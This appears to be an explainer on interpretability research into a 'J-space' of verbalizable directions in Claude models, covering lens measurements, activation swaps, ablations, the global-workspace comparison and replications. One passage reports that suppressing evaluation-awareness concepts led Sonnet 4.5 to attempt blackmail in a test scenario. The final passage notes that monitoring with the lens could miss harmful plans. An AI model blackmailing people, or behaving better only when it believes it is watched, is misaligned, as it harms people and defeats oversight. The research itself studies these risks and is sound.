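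Twenty-five active vectors can represent fewer than 25 distinct ideas, because several tokens can name the same thing. For example, an autoencoder item for numerical limits had "limits", "Limit", "lím" and "limit" among its top lens tokens. After the model read the single word "shark", its readout contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the figure of 25 with human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items. They suspect that redundant tokens inflate Claude's figure, and that the 25 vectors may be best understood as a single context.

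The count can also be too low, because it misses concepts that have no token of their own. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues point this out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited.

The number of tokens active at once also doesn't determine how many bits they carry. Specifying any 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 330 bits, not counting how strongly each one is active. If the 25 always came as a fixed set belonging to one of 1,000 equally likely topics, specifying them would take about 10 bits.

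To measure the share of variance explained by the lens vectors, Gurnee and colleagues used as many vectors as the median occupancy and subtracted the variance explained by the same number of random directions. The difference was at most 10% in the five workspace layers they measured. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, warns against reading this as a tenth of the model's dimensions or a tenth of its information. The lens vectors in the workspace layers spread across most of the stream's dimensions, and variance does not measure information.

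### Lists of eighty words

To estimate the number of ideas more closely, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model comma-separated lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it reached the lens's top 25 in at least one workspace layer.

When the words in the list were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present at any comma. This number stayed flat as the list grew because older words dropped out. Only one or two words were present at a single layer, so much of the apparent capacity comes from different layers holding different words.

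When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after the model had read only the first few, including words it had not yet read. The count can reach 80 because it pools the top 25 words from each of the 14 sampled layers in the workspace band, which gives 350 places. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the category through the words that belong to it, rather than recalling the entries one by one.

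Prediction may explain part of the difference, because the lens picks out directions that promote present and future words. After a comma, the next word is likely to be another animal if the list is of animals, but no particular word is likely if the list is random. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that next-token predictions sometimes appear in the workspace layers.

When the subject changed, the old words quickly left the readout. After eight animals, a single colour was enough for colour words to dominate. In lists of four categories with 20 words each, words stayed in the readout throughout their own block and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. So new content, rather than the number of tokens that had passed, displaced the old words.

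| Measure | Unit | Result in Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | Lens vectors active at one position and layer | About 25 (median) |
| Variance beyond random directions | Share of the activation's variance | At most 10% |
| Unrelated words, all workspace layers | Words already read | About 6 |
| Unrelated words, one layer | Words already read | 1 to 2 |

These figures describe a limit on what one position holds in verbalizable form, not on what the model can remember. Attention can retrieve stored vectors from any earlier position, so a word that no longer appears in the readout at the latest comma is still available from the position where it occurred.

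How much two tasks interfere seems to depend on what they require. Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a sentence while concentrating on two other things. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same token about as often as chance predicts (46% observed, 53% expected). A concept and the answer to a silent calculation appeared together less often than chance predicts (9% observed, 29% expected). The answer reached the top five somewhere in the response in 95% of trials when the calculation was the only extra task, and in 72% when the model also had to concentrate on a concept.

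### A small share of variance with a large effect

Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The word "Soccer" was prominent in the readout just before the model gave it as its answer. When they swapped the activation's coordinates along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" lens vectors, the model answered "Rugby". This was expected because they had derived the vectors from effects on output.

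The researchers tested whether the rest of the model's representation of a concept could do the same. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. Then they split the vector into a J-space part, made of 16 lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance. They scaled both parts to the same length and repeated the swaps.

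In a separate experiment, they used 90 questions with an unstated intermediate, like the one about the spider. They built a vector for each intermediate by averaging over different prompts that implied it, then split it the same way, using 25 lens vectors. The J-space part typically held 10–15% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers (naming) | New answer ranked first (unstated intermediate) |
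|---|---|---|
| Pure lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | No effect | 6% |

The J-space part has 6.5% of the variance, so it is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. Scaling both parts to the same length makes the J-space part nearly four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it was originally. The naming result is therefore good evidence that J-space directions are far more effective for their size, but weaker evidence about how much each part contributes at its natural strength.

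The last row comes from a control called clamping. The remainder might work indirectly, by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. To block this route, Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant lens coordinates at their values from an unedited run.

In the naming test, clamping almost guarantees the outcome because the clamp covered every layer, and in the last layers a token's lens vector is close to the direction that sets its output score. Fixing the coordinate for "Rugby" there largely fixes the score for "Rugby", whatever route the information took. The other experiment is more convincing because the researchers clamped the intermediate and its associated words but measured the answer, which is a different word. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that most of the remainder's effect passes through verbalizable directions.

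The vector for "spider" might also work only because it already contains some of the vector for "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping intermediates with swapping answers at different depths. Swapping the intermediate took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier, which supports the idea that the two are separate steps.

The lens has the same limitation as a probe, because a word can appear in its readout without affecting the output, much like the count in the final object tokens of Huang and Chang's network. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout equally often whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage or notice a switch of language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named and changed its answer for the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo,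 but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Sometimes the readout lacked information that the model was clearly using. While continuing text with lines of a fixed width, the model broke lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers appeared at 20 positions. A swap that replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed that answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks.

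Several operations can also use the same lens vector. Replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector made the model give China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for numbers. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that do not match the vectors for number words.

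### Removing the strongest vectors

For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit would disrupt unspoken reasoning more than the choice of the next word. They tested three strengths of the edit, which differed in how many layers it covered.

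The strongest version of the edit reduced accuracy to near zero on questions that require an unstated intermediate step. It barely affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, judging grammar, finding the odd one out or extracting an answer from a passage. The edited Sonnet 4.5 performed well below the smaller, unedited Claude Haiku 4.5 on analogies, summaries, translation, decoding a simple cipher, trivia questions and writing sonnets.

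Mathematical word problems provide the most informative comparison, because the only difference is whether the model writes out its working. The edit did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written steps perform functions that the J-space would otherwise perform. This fits the line-of-thought explanation well, since a written result remains in the text for later positions to use.

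The comparison across tasks is harder to interpret because most of the spared tasks involve choosing among a few options or copying a phrase, while the damaged ones mostly require the model to produce its own words. Removing word directions could harm free writing even if the model could still reason. Accuracy on trivia questions also fell sharply, even though Gurnee and colleagues list recalling a single fact among the automatic tasks that do not need the J-space. Testing the same questions in multiple-choice and open form would help separate reasoning from word production.

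Gurnee and colleagues also studied evaluation awareness with a more targeted removal. In a blackmail scenario, they removed the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and contributed to the invited commentary, suggests that part of this may happen simply because the edit stops the model from writing certain words, which then changes the rest of its reasoning. He still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it did not mention a test.

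### From privileged directions to a workspace

According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel and compete to place information in a shared store of limited capacity, which then broadcasts its contents to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has a similar role in a language model, because the model can report the J-space's contents, call them up when instructed and use them in several kinds of reasoning.

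The researchers also looked for broadcasting in the weights. In the workspace layers, the next MLP amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and a few attention heads copied lens vectors between positions especially well. After the researchers disabled these heads, which made up 1% of the heads in those layers, the model reported concepts injected into its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. Disabling random heads did not reduce the rate.

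Butlin and colleagues accept that some representations are unusually accessible, but treat whether they form one system as a separate question. Different representations might become accessible through separate mechanisms and affect the model in different ways. The lens would still group them together, because it selects directions for their influence on later words. The wide influence of lens vectors is therefore partly a result of how Gurnee and colleagues chose them. Butlin and colleagues find the evidence from the attention heads promising but inconclusive, since averages over many vectors could hide heads that copy only fragments of the J-space. They add that the brain theory requires separate modules for the workspace to connect, and Gurnee and colleagues did not show that Claude has any.

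The theory also involves competition for entry. In the brain, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends either to trigger a large, sustained response, which neuroscientists call ignition, or to fade. Gurnee and colleagues imitated this by replacing the initial vector of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the mixture. From about 38% of the model's depth, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. This measurement does not use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at that depth. However, the part of the activation outside the J-space also settled on one country, though somewhat later and less sharply, so committing to one interpretation is not unique to the J-space.

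Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, are more favourable and call the discovery a landmark, but they also list differences from the brain. The J-space consists of directions in units that also carry everything else, so it has no neurons of its own. Feedback loops sustain the contents of the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers once per token, although later layers and later tokens may partly make up for this.

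The neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejects the comparison. According to AXRLab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel objects that Gurnee and colleagues dropped most of the theory's requirements and kept only those that naturally accompany the ability to report. He also notes that the logit lens already captures much of the same structure, and that Gurnee and colleagues drew the boundaries of the workspace layers after seeing the data. They concede the last two points. An earlier preprint, *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, scored language models on six features of a workspace, including limited capacity and persistence, and found at most partial evidence.

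The evidence is much stronger for the narrower conclusion that some word-related directions in these models disproportionately affect the models' reports and certain kinds of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experiences, and their experiments do not settle that question.

### Results on open models

Anyone with a model's weights can compute the lens with fairly little compute. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, ten prompts were enough for it to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens. *JLence* reimplements the lens from the published description and runs it on a laptop for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The explainer *J-Space* tried a spider question on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. "Spiders" ranked first in the Jacobian lens readout at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer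 26. *J-Space* tested this on a single prompt and did not intervene on the model.

Nanda and two colleagues attempted a fuller replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, with mixed results:

- Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported.
- The experiments on other languages and on typing errors replicated.
- The division into bands of layers was less clean.
- The experiments on rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

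The most troubling result concerns questions with an unstated intermediate step. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate, whereas in Claude swapping the intermediate took effect earlier. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a direction for capital cities, the model can combine two clues at once without first working out the country. Nanda still finds the main claim, that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, convincing. But the evidence for the finer structure, including the measured capacity, comes almost entirely from Anthropic's models.

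### Concepts without a token

The lens has one vector per token, so it can only show "blackmail" as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues tested questions whose unstated intermediate answer was one to four tokens long, and the lens recovered far fewer of the longer ones. They also built a template lens by averaging activations from passages written to lead up to a chosen word. It worked about equally well at every length, and swapping its vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. But researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate one.

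A list of active words also does not show how the words relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a statement, a question or a denial. At some positions, the researchers cannot make sense of the top words and do not know whether they reflect noise, concepts without a token or meaning that the researchers fail to recognise.

The near-zero occupancy in early layers is ambiguous for a similar reason. The model may not yet have formed verbalizable concepts there, or the concepts may be in a format that an average slope over so many later layers cannot capture. The abrupt choice between two countries at 38% of the depth suggests a real change in the model, but Gurnee and colleagues leave both explanations open. They also have not found what causes a representation to enter the J-space.

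These gaps matter if developers want to use the lens to monitor a model's intentions. Gurnee and colleagues consider it useful for flagging transcripts but not sufficient by itself. A plan might lack a single-token name, and training might make a harmful behaviour so automatic that, like the line breaks, it never depends on the J-space.
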